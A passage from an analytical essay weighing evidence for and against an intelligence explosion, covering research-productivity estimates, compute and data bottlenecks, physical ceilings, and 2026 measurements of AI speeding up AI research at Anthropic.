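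Chollet also argues that exceptionally intelligent people don't take over the world or solve all its great problems. Yudkowsky points out that human brains are all very similar, and that none is a hundred times larger than the rest. Someone who had met only chimpanzees, including the cleverest ones, could not have inferred that no animal would ever reach the Moon. This seems right, so the range of human ability is poor evidence about machines.

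Chollet's argument about science is stronger. Scientists use their discoveries to make better instruments and computers, which help them make more discoveries, so science is already a self-improving system. Yet Chollet thinks it progresses at a steady pace, even though the effort put into it has grown exponentially. He says physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950.

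Yudkowsky broadly agrees about recent history but blames bureaucracy and the limits of human brains. Each new scientist has to learn the field from scratch, while a trained AI system can be copied. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, who agrees with parts of Chollet's essay, thinks scientific progress has been accelerating because better tools produce still better tools. It is hard to say who is right because there is no agreed unit for progress in physics.

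The comparison with science also leaves out that discoveries in AI can make AI researchers think faster or allow the best ones to be copied, which discoveries in physics have not done for physicists. Chollet anticipates this objection and argues that brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky doubts this. He guesses that if AI researchers thought a thousand times faster, the field might progress about fifty times faster, with the gain limited by their experiments' need for computers.

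### Thorstad's five reasons

The philosopher David Thorstad has written the most systematic version of the case. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence. He objects only to the assumption that growth will then accelerate for long enough to carry it far beyond. In brief, his reasons are:

- The claim is extraordinary, so it needs extraordinary evidence.
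- Good ideas get harder to find.
- A single bottleneck can hold up the whole process.
- Growth runs into physical limits.
- Intelligence rises more slowly than the computing power behind it.

Thorstad supports the last reason with evidence that extends Felten's point beyond chess. He cites a 2022 study in which Neil Thompson and colleagues found that exponential growth in computing power brought roughly linear gains in each of five fields: chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the search for oil. Thorstad adds that the number of transistors on the best chips rose 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, yet few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Both observations are fair, but they concern the gains from extra hardware, and an AI researcher can also improve the software.

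He also warns against extending a curve just because it has been steep. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a curve to world population growth that predicted an infinite population in 2026. The population in 2026 is a little over 8 billion.

Thorstad finds Chalmers's evidence for the proportionality thesis weak. Chalmers suggested that a modest difference in design ability between Turing and an average person produced a huge difference in results, the computer. Thorstad replies that this is one observation from the start of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. He adds that Turing probably had contemporaries who were more intelligent but worse at designing machines.

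These criticisms show that the case for indefinite acceleration is weak, but an explosion doesn't require acceleration to continue indefinitely. A commenter on *summary against the singularity hypothesis*, a forum post about Thorstad's paper, accepts that bottlenecks may exist but doubts that they rule out a fast take-off. To do so, a bottleneck would have to appear early enough and be hard enough to get around.

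Thorstad also discusses an equation from the philosopher Nick Bostrom:

$$\text{rate of improvement}=\frac{\text{optimisation power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

Optimisation power is quality-adjusted design effort, and recalcitrance is how much effort each further improvement takes. When Thorstad says that ideas get harder to find, he means that recalcitrance rises. He makes this explicit in a note, explaining that diminishing research productivity concerns what a *fixed* amount of research produces. An AI that improves itself also increases the amount of research, so the outcome depends on how quickly optimisation power and recalcitrance each grow.

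### How far research productivity has fallen

The best-known evidence on recalcitrance comes from "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?", a 2020 paper by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. They compared research effort with results in several industries and across the US economy, and found that ideas were getting harder to find "everywhere we look". *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, by the think tank EIG, quotes that line and adds that the share of inventors in the US workforce more than quadrupled between 1980 and 2020 while productivity growth lagged.

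Their most famous finding is that sustaining Moore's law, measured by transistors per chip, took about 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. Thorstad gives examples from other fields. In the 1950s, drug companies won US approval for more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, but by the 2000s they won approval for less than one. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries increased agricultural research spending by over 60%, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15%.

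Moore's law is much less discouraging for AI than it looks, though sceptics often cite it as a warning. From 1971 to 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, while research effort doubled about four times. When both grow steadily, dividing the first figure by the second gives the research returns, λ/β, which here are about 5, far above the threshold of 1.

Each doubling of the number of transistors took about 14% more research effort than the one before. If each doubling had also doubled the number of researchers, then after twenty doublings the next step would have been about 15 times as hard, but a million times as many researchers would have been available to work on it. Progress can therefore accelerate even while research productivity falls.

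Packing more transistors onto a chip did not create more chip designers. Chip companies also need factories and machinery, and transistor counts don't measure intelligence. So the example shows only that an 18-fold fall in productivity doesn't by itself prevent acceleration, not that AI will accelerate.

Returns look much lower in other fields. Bloom and colleagues' estimate for the whole US economy implies returns of about a third. At that rate, each doubling of productivity takes more than eight times as much research effort as the last, so doubling the workforce would not be enough. A forecast for AI therefore depends heavily on which of these fields AI research resembles.

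### Estimates for software and AI

Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho, who worked at the research group Epoch AI, tried to measure research returns for software in 2024. Their basic method was to compare how fast research effort and efficiency had grown. For example, if effort doubles every 24 months and efficiency every 17, the returns are 24/17, or about 1.4.

That is roughly what they found for computer vision, where a more efficient model needs less compute to reach a given accuracy. For Stockfish, a leading chess program, they estimated about 0.8. The two estimates fall on opposite sides of the threshold, but both are uncertain enough that the true values could be on the same side.

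Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson reviewed evidence of this kind for Forethought in 2025 and concluded that returns in AI software could well be above 1. In a companion paper, Davidson and Tom Houlden used a range of 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. Each time efficiency doubles, keeping up the pace takes 5.7 times as much research labour at the bottom of that range and 1.2 times as much at the top. We therefore can't tell from current estimates whether the loop would accelerate or slow down.

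More recent evidence points towards the lower end. According to Noah Smith's economics blog, Noahpinion, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas (2026) found that AI progress has sped up but that each unit of it costs more than the last. They modelled the feedback loop and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely. Ramez Naam, who has also estimated the loop's strength, draws a similar conclusion.

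We would expect the price of progress to rise whenever β is above zero, so a rising price doesn't settle whether returns are below 1. The unit of progress also matters. If each extra point on a capability index cost twice as much as the last but made AI systems three times as productive at research, each point would take less AI labour even as its dollar cost rose. Much of the spending also goes on compute, which researchers may not need in the same proportion later.

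### What human research can show

All these estimates come from periods when people did nearly all the research. They are still useful because they show how difficult the problems were, and as Thorstad argues, a problem doesn't get easier just because a machine is working on it. If each doubling of efficiency in computer vision had needed a hundred times as many researchers, an intelligence explosion would look unlikely.

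But the estimates may be biased in either direction. Compute grew along with the number of researchers, so a method that credits all the progress to researchers makes their labour look more productive than it was. On the other hand, a growing field may hire less talented people, and new researchers must spend years learning what is already known, whereas AI companies could copy their best system. Thorstad concedes that accumulated knowledge is less of a burden for machines, though he thinks this burden accounts for only part of the decline in productivity.

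Also, researchers can estimate only the ratio λ/β from steady growth, not the difference between λ and β, which determines how sharply the loop would accelerate or slow. The data cover only discoveries already made. Returns could drop as researchers approach the most efficient possible algorithms, or rise if someone finds a new approach with plenty of easy improvements.

The largest gap concerns AI labour. The reply that a growing workforce can overcome diminishing returns assumes that more copies of an AI researcher can keep finding what more human researchers would have found.

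### The apple-picking model

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, drop that assumption. They picture research as picking apples from a tree. People are slow but can reach every apple. AI agents are cheap and fast but can reach only the lower ones. If *h* is the share of apples within the agents' reach, then

$$\text{apples left}=h\,e^{-r_Hx_H-r_Ax_A}+(1-h)\,e^{-r_Hx_H}$$

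where $x_H$ and $x_A$ are the amounts spent on people and agents, and $r_H$ and $r_A$ are how quickly each finds apples. Suppose that half the apples are low ones and that people have already picked 60% of both kinds, leaving 40% of the total. Agents can quickly bring that down to 20%. After that, a thousand more agents would pick nothing.

In this model, a new agent produces a burst of progress, which then stalls, while people continue at their old rate. Cunningham and Shetty estimated in early 2026 that agents could improve well-studied algorithms by about as much as a professional could in a week to a month. Running an agent twice would not double that gain.

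The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent work on the training code of a small language model for two days. It tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, which together cut the training time by about 11%. In a public contest to train a similar model as fast as possible, people and AI systems cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes. One human invention, an optimiser called Muon, saved 21% in one step. Two of the AI contributions saved about 1% each by applying standard tricks.

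This is a better description of early agents than a model that treats them as interchangeable with human researchers. It doesn't rule out an explosion, though, because apples make the agents taller, meaning that each improvement to AI helps produce a new generation with a longer reach. If every extra centimetre of reach exposes three apples, and each apple adds 0.4 centimetres to the next generation's reach, then each gain in reach is 1.2 times the one before, and growth speeds up without human help. If there are only two apples per centimetre, each gain is 0.8 times the one before, and growth fades. The tree might be dense in some places and sparse in others, so the process could accelerate for a while and then stall.

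Cunningham and Shetty call this version a proof of concept, and nobody has measured how many of the possible improvements are easy to find. They suspect that pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of making a language model, has relatively few easy ones, because it takes so long to find out whether a change works at full scale. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel is more optimistic. In a passage that Noahpinion quotes, he argues that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics AI is already good at, in which persistence and connections between neighbouring fields lead to many easy gains.

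In mathematics, at least, the range of problems that AI agents could solve grew quickly during 2026. Cunningham and Shetty quote Terence Tao as saying that AI had helped solve about fifty of Erdős's problems and that some six hundred remained. By the end of November, AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem and helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, neither of which was an easy problem. It is therefore risky to assume that the agents' limits in early 2026 will last. But this progress is not enough to show that the self-improvement loop accelerates, because people and growing amounts of compute also helped build the newer models.

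## Computing power, data and other limits

An intelligence explosion needs enough compute to start and, if each further gain takes more chips than the last, a growing supply to continue.

### Enough compute to start

Researchers measure training compute in operations, each roughly one addition or multiplication. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that a person's learning takes about 10²⁴ operations. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. The comparison is rough because nobody is sure how to count a brain's operations, but AI companies can evidently afford as much compute as human learning seems to need.

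Once a company has trained a model, it can run many copies. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) reports that more than 30,000 research and engineering agents were running at once on Anthropic's internal platform. That is clearly enough computing power for AI to take part in AI research. A machine that surpasses people at everything might need more, but the self-improvement loop can begin without such a machine.

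### Researchers and experiments

It is much less clear whether progress can continue on a fixed stock of chips. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, but those researchers also need chips for their experiments.

Economists call two inputs substitutes if plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other, and complements if it can't. A common formula covers both cases:

$$F=\left(\tfrac12K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}+\tfrac12L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

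F is research output, K is the number of experiments the chips allow, and L is the number of researchers. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily experiments and researchers can replace each other. (Tadepalli's σ measured how easily one research task could replace another.) At σ = 1, the formula becomes the square root of K × L.

Suppose a company can run 100 experiments a month and cannot buy more chips. Its output depends on the number of researchers as follows:

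| Researchers | σ = 0.5 (complements) | σ = 1 | σ = 2 (substitutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 182 | 316 | 433 |
| 1,000,000 | 200 | 10,000 | 255,000 |

With σ = 0.5, a million researchers produce only twice as much as a hundred. They can plan each experiment more carefully, but most of them are waiting for chips to run experiments on. If σ is 2 instead, the researchers can largely replace experiments with thought.

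Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out what this means for the software loop. In the notation of Jones's equation, with compute fixed, growth accelerates without limit under these conditions:

- **If σ is above 1**, λ must be greater than β, as before.
- **If σ is exactly 1**, (1 − γ)λ must be greater than β, where γ is the weight of compute in research. If γ is two-thirds, research returns must be above 3 instead of 1.
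- **If σ is below 1**, β must be negative, which means that ideas get easier to find.

The last condition is very hard to meet. If ideas got easier to find, a fixed team of human researchers would already make faster and faster progress. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, so in their model a software explosion is unlikely unless σ is at least 1.

One study tried to estimate σ, which measures how easily compute and researchers can substitute for each other, from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages in those years. If compute and researchers are close substitutes, the companies should have responded by using much more compute per employee. They did, and the estimate of σ was 2.58.

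The second version of the model counts experiments close to the size of the best current models, not raw compute. Those models grew so quickly that the price of such an experiment rose faster than wages, even as each operation got cheaper. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, which suggests that extra staff could not replace the experiments. This time the estimate of σ was −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that the inputs cannot replace each other at all.

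So the same data suggest that an explosion is possible or that it is very unlikely, depending on what counts as an experiment. Neither answer deserves much confidence. There were only 27 observations, and for some of them Whitfill and Wu had to piece together wages from job postings and similar sources. They also had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This is a particular problem for the second version, because it implies that the number of large experiments never changed. If the first version were right, adding training compute to the analysis should not have changed σ, but σ changed enormously.

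The calculation also assumes that AI would be no better than people at learning from small experiments. If people can draw reliable conclusions from runs a thousandth of full size, but AI could do so from runs a ten-thousandth of full size, the same chips could run ten times as many useful experiments.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

Small experiments are less useful if the best ideas only work well in large models. There is some evidence that this has been true of language models.

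In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed well-known algorithmic improvements from a small model and measured how much more compute it then needed for training. Together, the improvements they tested had made training only about eight times as efficient. The earlier estimate they started from was that better algorithms had made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023.

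Much of the missing gain seems to come from a change in the type of model. Before 2017, many language models were LSTMs, which process text one word after another. Nearly all of today's are transformers, which can compare all the words in a passage at once. When Gundlach and colleagues trained both types at several sizes, the LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. If that trend continued up to the larger training runs of 2023, the LSTM would need 352 times as much.

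Another gain came from better balancing model size against the amount of training text, which also matters more in larger runs. Together with the smaller improvements, this brings the total gain to a factor of about 3,360. Counted in doublings, 88% of that gain depends on scale.

If this is right, part of what looks like steady discovery is the growing value of old discoveries. Suppose developers found nothing new but trained the same type of transformer with more compute every year. Their algorithms would seem to improve by about 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, because the transformer's advantage grows with compute, but wouldn't improve at all when compared with an ordinary transformer. The apparent improvement would end if compute stopped growing.

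Fixed compute would also make new ideas of this kind harder to find, because an idea that looks mediocre in a small test might be excellent in a run too large for the available compute.

In Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), Tom Davidson argues that a shortage of data probably wouldn't prevent an explosion, but he treats slower algorithmic progress under constant training compute as a serious problem. If holding training compute constant made algorithmic progress half as fast, Forethought's median estimate of research returns would fall from 1.2 to 0.6, well below the threshold.

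The evidence has large gaps, though. Gundlach and colleagues' biggest model had about 29 million adjustable numbers, far fewer than the leading models of 2023, so most of the total comes from extending a trend to larger models. A slightly different trend for LSTMs would change the total considerably. The study also ends in 2023 and covers only pre-training, where a model learns to predict text. Much of the later progress came from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for doing tasks well.

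### What Anthropic disclosed about its models

Kaplan has access to more recent figures, which suggest that ever-larger training runs are less important than they seemed. He writes that algorithmic progress has driven most of the recent growth in model capabilities. Some Claude models advanced the frontier with fewer than 10²⁶ training operations, and outside estimates of their compute have usually been too high.

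He also published data on pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. According to IT之家's Chinese-language report *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, three successive versions of Claude Sonnet, 3.5 to 3.7, had almost the same loss, but their scores on Anthropic's version of a general capability index rose from 130 to 133 and then 140. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than its o3 model but scored 137 to o3's 149. These gains still required compute for reinforcement learning, but they did not require a better text predictor.

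IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports a stronger conclusion from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who thinks progress may keep speeding up without much larger training runs as AI takes over more of the research on algorithms.

This weakens the argument from Gundlach and colleagues, but it doesn't remove the compute bottleneck. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. A company can train a model fairly cheaply after spending a great deal on finding out how. *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, cites research showing that most R&D compute goes to producing data and internal research rather than to final training runs. The disclosures are therefore evidence mainly against a shortage of compute for training, and we still don't know how badly a shortage of compute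 for experiments would slow the loop.

The ability of OpenAI's models to predict text improved much faster in 2026. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that the company credits this mainly to long-term research and investment in compute.

AI companies probably have better evidence. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR's November 2026 review of Anthropic found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding.

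### Loops that produce more compute

Everything so far assumes that the stock of chips stays the same. AI could also help to improve and build chips, which creates two more feedback loops. Forethought compares them with the software loop:

| Loop | What AI does | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates by itself | Room for growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Improves algorithms, data and training | About 3 months to train a leading model | 50% | 10¹²-fold |
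| Chip technology | Designs better chips | Many months to adapt factories and make the chips | 65% | 10⁶-fold |
| Chip production | Builds factories and chips, using robots | Years to build a factory | 80% | 10⁵-fold with energy captured on Earth |

The room for growth is in effective compute, which combines the number of chips, their speed and software efficiency. The percentages are rough guesses that exclude human obstacles such as regulation or war.

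The slower loops are more likely to accelerate. Research returns in chip technology have historically been about 5, whether measured by transistors per chip or by computing power per dollar. Chip production could grow more simply, because twice as many robots can build twice as many factories and robots. If the robots also get slightly better at building, each doubling comes sooner than the last. Scarce materials could prevent this, though in the past new methods have usually more than made up for shortages.

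The strict definition of self-sustaining acceleration holds compute fixed. But if AI designs and builds the chips, the extra compute comes from the feedback loop, so it seems reasonable to count it. A lack of compute for software research might then delay an explosion by years without preventing it. In one of Forethought's scenarios, the feedback from software and chip design is too weak to accelerate progress, and an explosion begins slowly once robots can build chip factories.

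Chip production can't keep growing at its recent pace indefinitely. In *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), Redwood Research expected growth in training compute to slow by around 2029, because either money or factory capacity would run short. AI chips already used roughly 15% of that capacity in May 2025, which left room for fewer than three doublings. Redwood Research thought that AI progress might slow two or three years after compute growth did. If the software loop depends on growing compute, how much AI could do in chipmaking by then would matter a lot.

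### Data and answers that are hard to check

Davidson divides data shortages into three types. A developer may have too few examples of a skill, examples that are not good enough, or no examples at all.

He isn't worried about the number of examples, because better software gets the same ability from less data as well as less compute, and researchers can use the same data in many experiments. Quality is a bigger problem, because much of what researchers call algorithmic progress may have come from better data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that data quality could account for most of that progress. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes how the text collections used to train open models changed. The 2019 collection consisted of web pages that enough Reddit users had recommended. By 2025, developers were training separate models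 to predict which pages would be most useful.

Filtering can only find the best work that people have already done. To improve beyond that level, AI has to produce better examples itself. This is fairly easy in mathematics and programming, where a model can write thousands of problems, attempt them all, and keep the answers that pass a check. The method works because checking an answer is often easier than finding it.

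In much of AI research, it may take a year to find out whether a research direction was a good choice, and by then many other things have changed. Some of the necessary knowledge has never been written down, such as how to coordinate dozens of projects or run a computing cluster the size of a small city. Tom Reed, formerly a researcher at the AI policy organisation GovAI, told the publication Transformer that this would lengthen a take-off by several years. He expects that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, gathering enough data would take months and the first attempt to use it would fail.

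Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training tasks for AI developers, described a similar shortage of experts. Some of the company's tasks teach models to resist attacks hidden in the text they read. Designing these tasks requires people who are very good at attacking models, and the number available to hire is limited.

Davidson answers that AI researchers could invent a method that learns from far less data. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, so such methods are possible. Learning methods also transfer between subjects much better than particular skills do. A network trained on chess plays Go badly, but the same training procedure can produce a strong player of either game.

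This is a good reply about what happens after an explosion in AI research, but it doesn't show that the explosion can get that far. Davidson accepts that a lack of data could delay the automation of AI research. He also expects AI to struggle with its own inventions at first. Today's models understand transformers partly because people have written many explanations of them and many programs that use them, and none of this would exist yet for a new type of model.

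He argues that these problems would slow every step by about the same proportion, so progress could still accelerate. For example, if each step took 50% longer, successive steps of 12, 9 and 6.75 months would become 18, 13.5 and about 10 months. Each step would still be shorter than the one before.

The arithmetic is right, but the constant proportion is an assumption. If the handicap also grew by a third at each step, all three steps would take 18 months, with no acceleration. Useful data might well get harder to produce as AI moves further from anything people have done, though it might also get easier, since more capable models should be better at writing and checking examples.

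AI research has an advantage over most fields because a computer can automatically measure whether a new training method helps a model predict text. But this measurement doesn't capture the gains from reinforcement learning. It also takes a lot of compute at full scale, so solving the data problem could make the compute problem worse.

### Ceilings

Even if no shortage stopped the self-improvement loop, improvement would have to end somewhere. Jeff Hawkins used this as an argument against the singularity in 2008. He said that a computer that could design faster computers might speed up progress for a while, but there are limits to how big and fast computers can be, so we would end up in the same place, just a bit sooner.

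In "Can Intelligence Explode?", a 2012 response to Chalmers, Marcus Hutter asked whether intelligence itself has a limit. He distinguished intelligence from speed. If a simulated society and everything around it ran a thousand times faster, people outside would see an explosion of activity, but those inside would notice no change and would be no more intelligent.

Hutter had also helped develop a formal measure of intelligence, based on how well an agent does on average across all computable environments. AIXI gets the highest possible score by definition, so intelligence in this sense can't grow to infinity. Noughts and crosses has a similar maximum, because a perfect player never loses and nobody can do better. But a maximum score doesn't show how far below it people are. A scale with a maximum can also make large improvements look small. A system that raises its success rate from 99% to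 99.99% gains less than one percentage point, but makes a hundredth as many mistakes.

Physics sets more definite limits. Ordinary computers erase information as they work, and by a principle named after the physicist Rolf Landauer, erasing one bit requires energy of at least

$$E=kT\ln2$$

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Forethought estimates that chips could improve about a hundredfold with current technology and about a millionfold before approaching this limit. Computers that avoid erasing information might go further.

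The limit for software is much less certain. Forethought's estimate of twelve factors of ten assumes that training the first AI to match top human experts takes 10²⁹ operations. Matching the efficiency of human learning would save five factors of ten, and Forethought guesses that another seven are possible beyond that. If 10²⁶ operations were enough to train such an AI, matching human learning would save only two factors of ten, and the total would fall to nine, which is still a billionfold improvement.

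These ceilings rule out endless growth, including the literal infinity in some of the equations, but they don't rule out an intelligence explosion. In the earlier example, AI ability doubles every generation, and generations shorten from twelve months to a minimum of one. If a hard ceiling is added at a million times the starting level, ability reaches it in month 64, and the ceiling makes no difference before then.

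A ceiling would probably slow progress before AI reached it, producing an S-curve. Ord points out that an equation for explosive growth could still describe most of the rise, even if it held only briefly. Hawkins may therefore be right that self-improving computers would end up at the same level people would eventually have brought them to. If that level is far beyond human ability, most people would call reaching it in years instead of centuries an intelligence explosion.

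A ceiling on capabilities would prevent an intelligence explosion only if it were close to the human level. The physical limits don't seem to be that low, but the current type of model might have a lower limit of its own. Today's models need far more examples than people do to learn a new skill, and they are worse at applying what they know in unfamiliar situations. Cunningham and colleagues note that if capabilities hit a hard ceiling, algorithmic efficiency could keep accelerating, making models cheaper without making them more capable.

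There was little sign of such a ceiling in 2026. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives the loss of its models on a fixed set of text as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for its latest models. It calls the latest models' new abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity transformative. The current approach could still level off, but researchers could then look for a different type of model, as they did when they replaced LSTMs with transformers.

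## Evidence from AI used in AI research

AI systems already help build their successors, so the self-improvement loop exists. AlphaEvolve shortened Gemini's training, and tens of thousands of agents work on research and engineering inside Anthropic. It is much harder to tell whether the loop is strong enough to keep speeding up progress without more people or chips.

### The 15% threshold

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues made a rough attempt to measure the loop. They rearranged their condition for self-sustaining acceleration so that it depends on three factors, which researchers can estimate separately:

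$$\frac{g_A}{g_R}\times\varepsilon\times x>1$$

- **$g_A/g_R$** is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency had been tripling every year, and so had research staff and the compute for experiments, so the ratio is about 1.
- **$\varepsilon$** measures how much more capable AI becomes as algorithms get more efficient. Capability here means a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results of many benchmarks. Among past models, doubling the training compute added about 4.5 points. Assuming that doubling efficiency does the same, $\varepsilon$ is about 6.5, which is 4.5 divided by the natural logarithm of 2.
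- **$x$** is the proportional gain in research productivity from one more ECI point.

The condition becomes 1 × 6.5 × *x* > 1, so *x* must be above 1/6.5, or about 15%. At that threshold, one extra point makes research 15% more productive. This eventually makes algorithms 15% more efficient than they would have been, which adds another point. Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive to reach the threshold.

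To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues started from February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet together with its coding agent, Claude Code. Studies at the time had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher than that model, and Anthropic's staff had by then reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. If each point raised productivity by the same percentage, that percentage was

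$$4^{1/16}-1\approx 9\%$$

This is a little over half the logarithmic rate required for the loop. Over 16 points, the required rate compounds to e^(16/6.5), so staff would have had to become nearly twelve times as productive to reach it.

The fourfold figure is very likely too high, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge. It also measures how much faster people work, while *x* concerns all research effort, including experiments that need chips. If labour accounts for 55% of research, a fourfold gain in labour raises total effort only about 2.1-fold, or 5% per point. In addition, staff gave the fourfold figure in a survey about Claude Mythos Preview, but the 16 points are a different model's lead.

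Other errors could push the estimate over the threshold. Epoch AI has estimated that algorithmic efficiency recently grew tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still tripled each year, $g_A/g_R$ would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to 7%, so a 9% gain would be enough. But research effort may be growing faster too. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Nobody outside the company can say how much this changes the ratio without knowing how large that share was.

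The 9% is also an average over the whole period, while acceleration depends on how much the next point adds. Cunningham and colleagues think this gain has been rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They conclude that the loop was not yet self-sustaining but could become so soon. A stronger conclusion seems unjustified, because replacing one input with another published estimate reverses the result.

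### Naam's more pessimistic estimate

The futurist Ramez Naam, also writing in September, thinks the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, compared with less than twice as strong on the previous calculation. He expects AI to improve very quickly by the standards of other technologies, but not explosively, and he accepts that forecasters have often underestimated it.

His estimate combines diminishing returns with evidence that AI can do little research unaided. As Noahpinion summarises the argument, each gain in capability should produce a smaller speed-up than the last, and keeping up the pace should take exponentially more compute and money. A model that needs frequent human help also adds much less research effort than one would expect from its benchmark scores.

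Naam's best evidence for this is OpenAI's records of its own research tasks. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's models succeeded without human intervention 86% of the time. Over the first seven months of 2026, the task length at which they succeeded 80% of the time was roughly 15 minutes. Estimates from coding benchmarks are much higher. METR had estimated that Mythos Preview could complete three-hour coding tasks 80% of the time. Naam's extrapolation from ECI scores gives about four hours for GPT-5.6 Sol and 11 hours for GPT-6 Astra, which are 16 and 44 times OpenAI's figure.

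Naam also cites an Anthropic chart in which the company's models collaborated on or led more than 90% of research and development tasks but completed none autonomously.

This is strong evidence that AI research in mid-2026 still needed people. It is weaker evidence about the strength of the loop, because AI can speed up research without doing any of it alone. A researcher who has to rescue an agent every 15 minutes may still finish a week's work in a day. Staff may also have given better models harder work, which could explain why OpenAI's July results were close to the average for the whole period even though its models had improved. Another possible explanation is that the improvements didn't matter for research.

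One of Naam's other arguments was that AI progress showed no sign of accelerating. That held up for about two months.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR examined Anthropic's internal data at the company's invitation from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published the results on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its main conclusion was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR warned that the true multiple could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.

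The public report centres on Anthropic's own version of the ECI, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR as saying that the company had made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the previous two years.

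METR could include unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three of them, which finished training between July and October. Zvi Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at released models could argue that there was a single jump with Mythos and no other change in pace. The unreleased models make that argument much harder to defend.

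METR also used about 15 interviews, staff surveys, records of code and computing, and the company's data on algorithmic efficiency. It was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, though other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. Researchers told METR that they mainly used AI as an assistant, though there were some signs that autonomous work would soon matter more.

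The comparison could exaggerate the change if progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. The index also favours tasks whose answers are easy to check. But METR might have underestimated the acceleration if automating further research tasks speeds up progress again.

### What staff say about their own productivity

The largest reported productivity gains come from the least reliable evidence, informal polls on Anthropic's internal chat system. Users of the company's best unreleased model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

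In the earlier calculation, the loop passes the 15% threshold if one model doubles research productivity compared with another and leads it by less than about 4.5 ECI points. The polls could therefore suggest that the loop had become self-sustaining. But Infobae reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and because speeding up one person's work doesn't speed up the whole company equally.

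In May, METR (2026) had made similar criticisms of a survey that Anthropic used in its February risk report. The problems included the sample size, the wording and the reliance on people's estimates of how much AI helps them, which METR had earlier found to be poor.

It isn't obvious what "four times as productive" means. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a strict interpretation. AI has sped up the company's labour fourfold if the company would be equally happy with no help from AI but with every technical employee able to work four hours for each real hour, without getting tired. The speed-up has to cover meetings, thinking and writing as well as code, and the article calls it very unlikely that Claude had achieved this by April.

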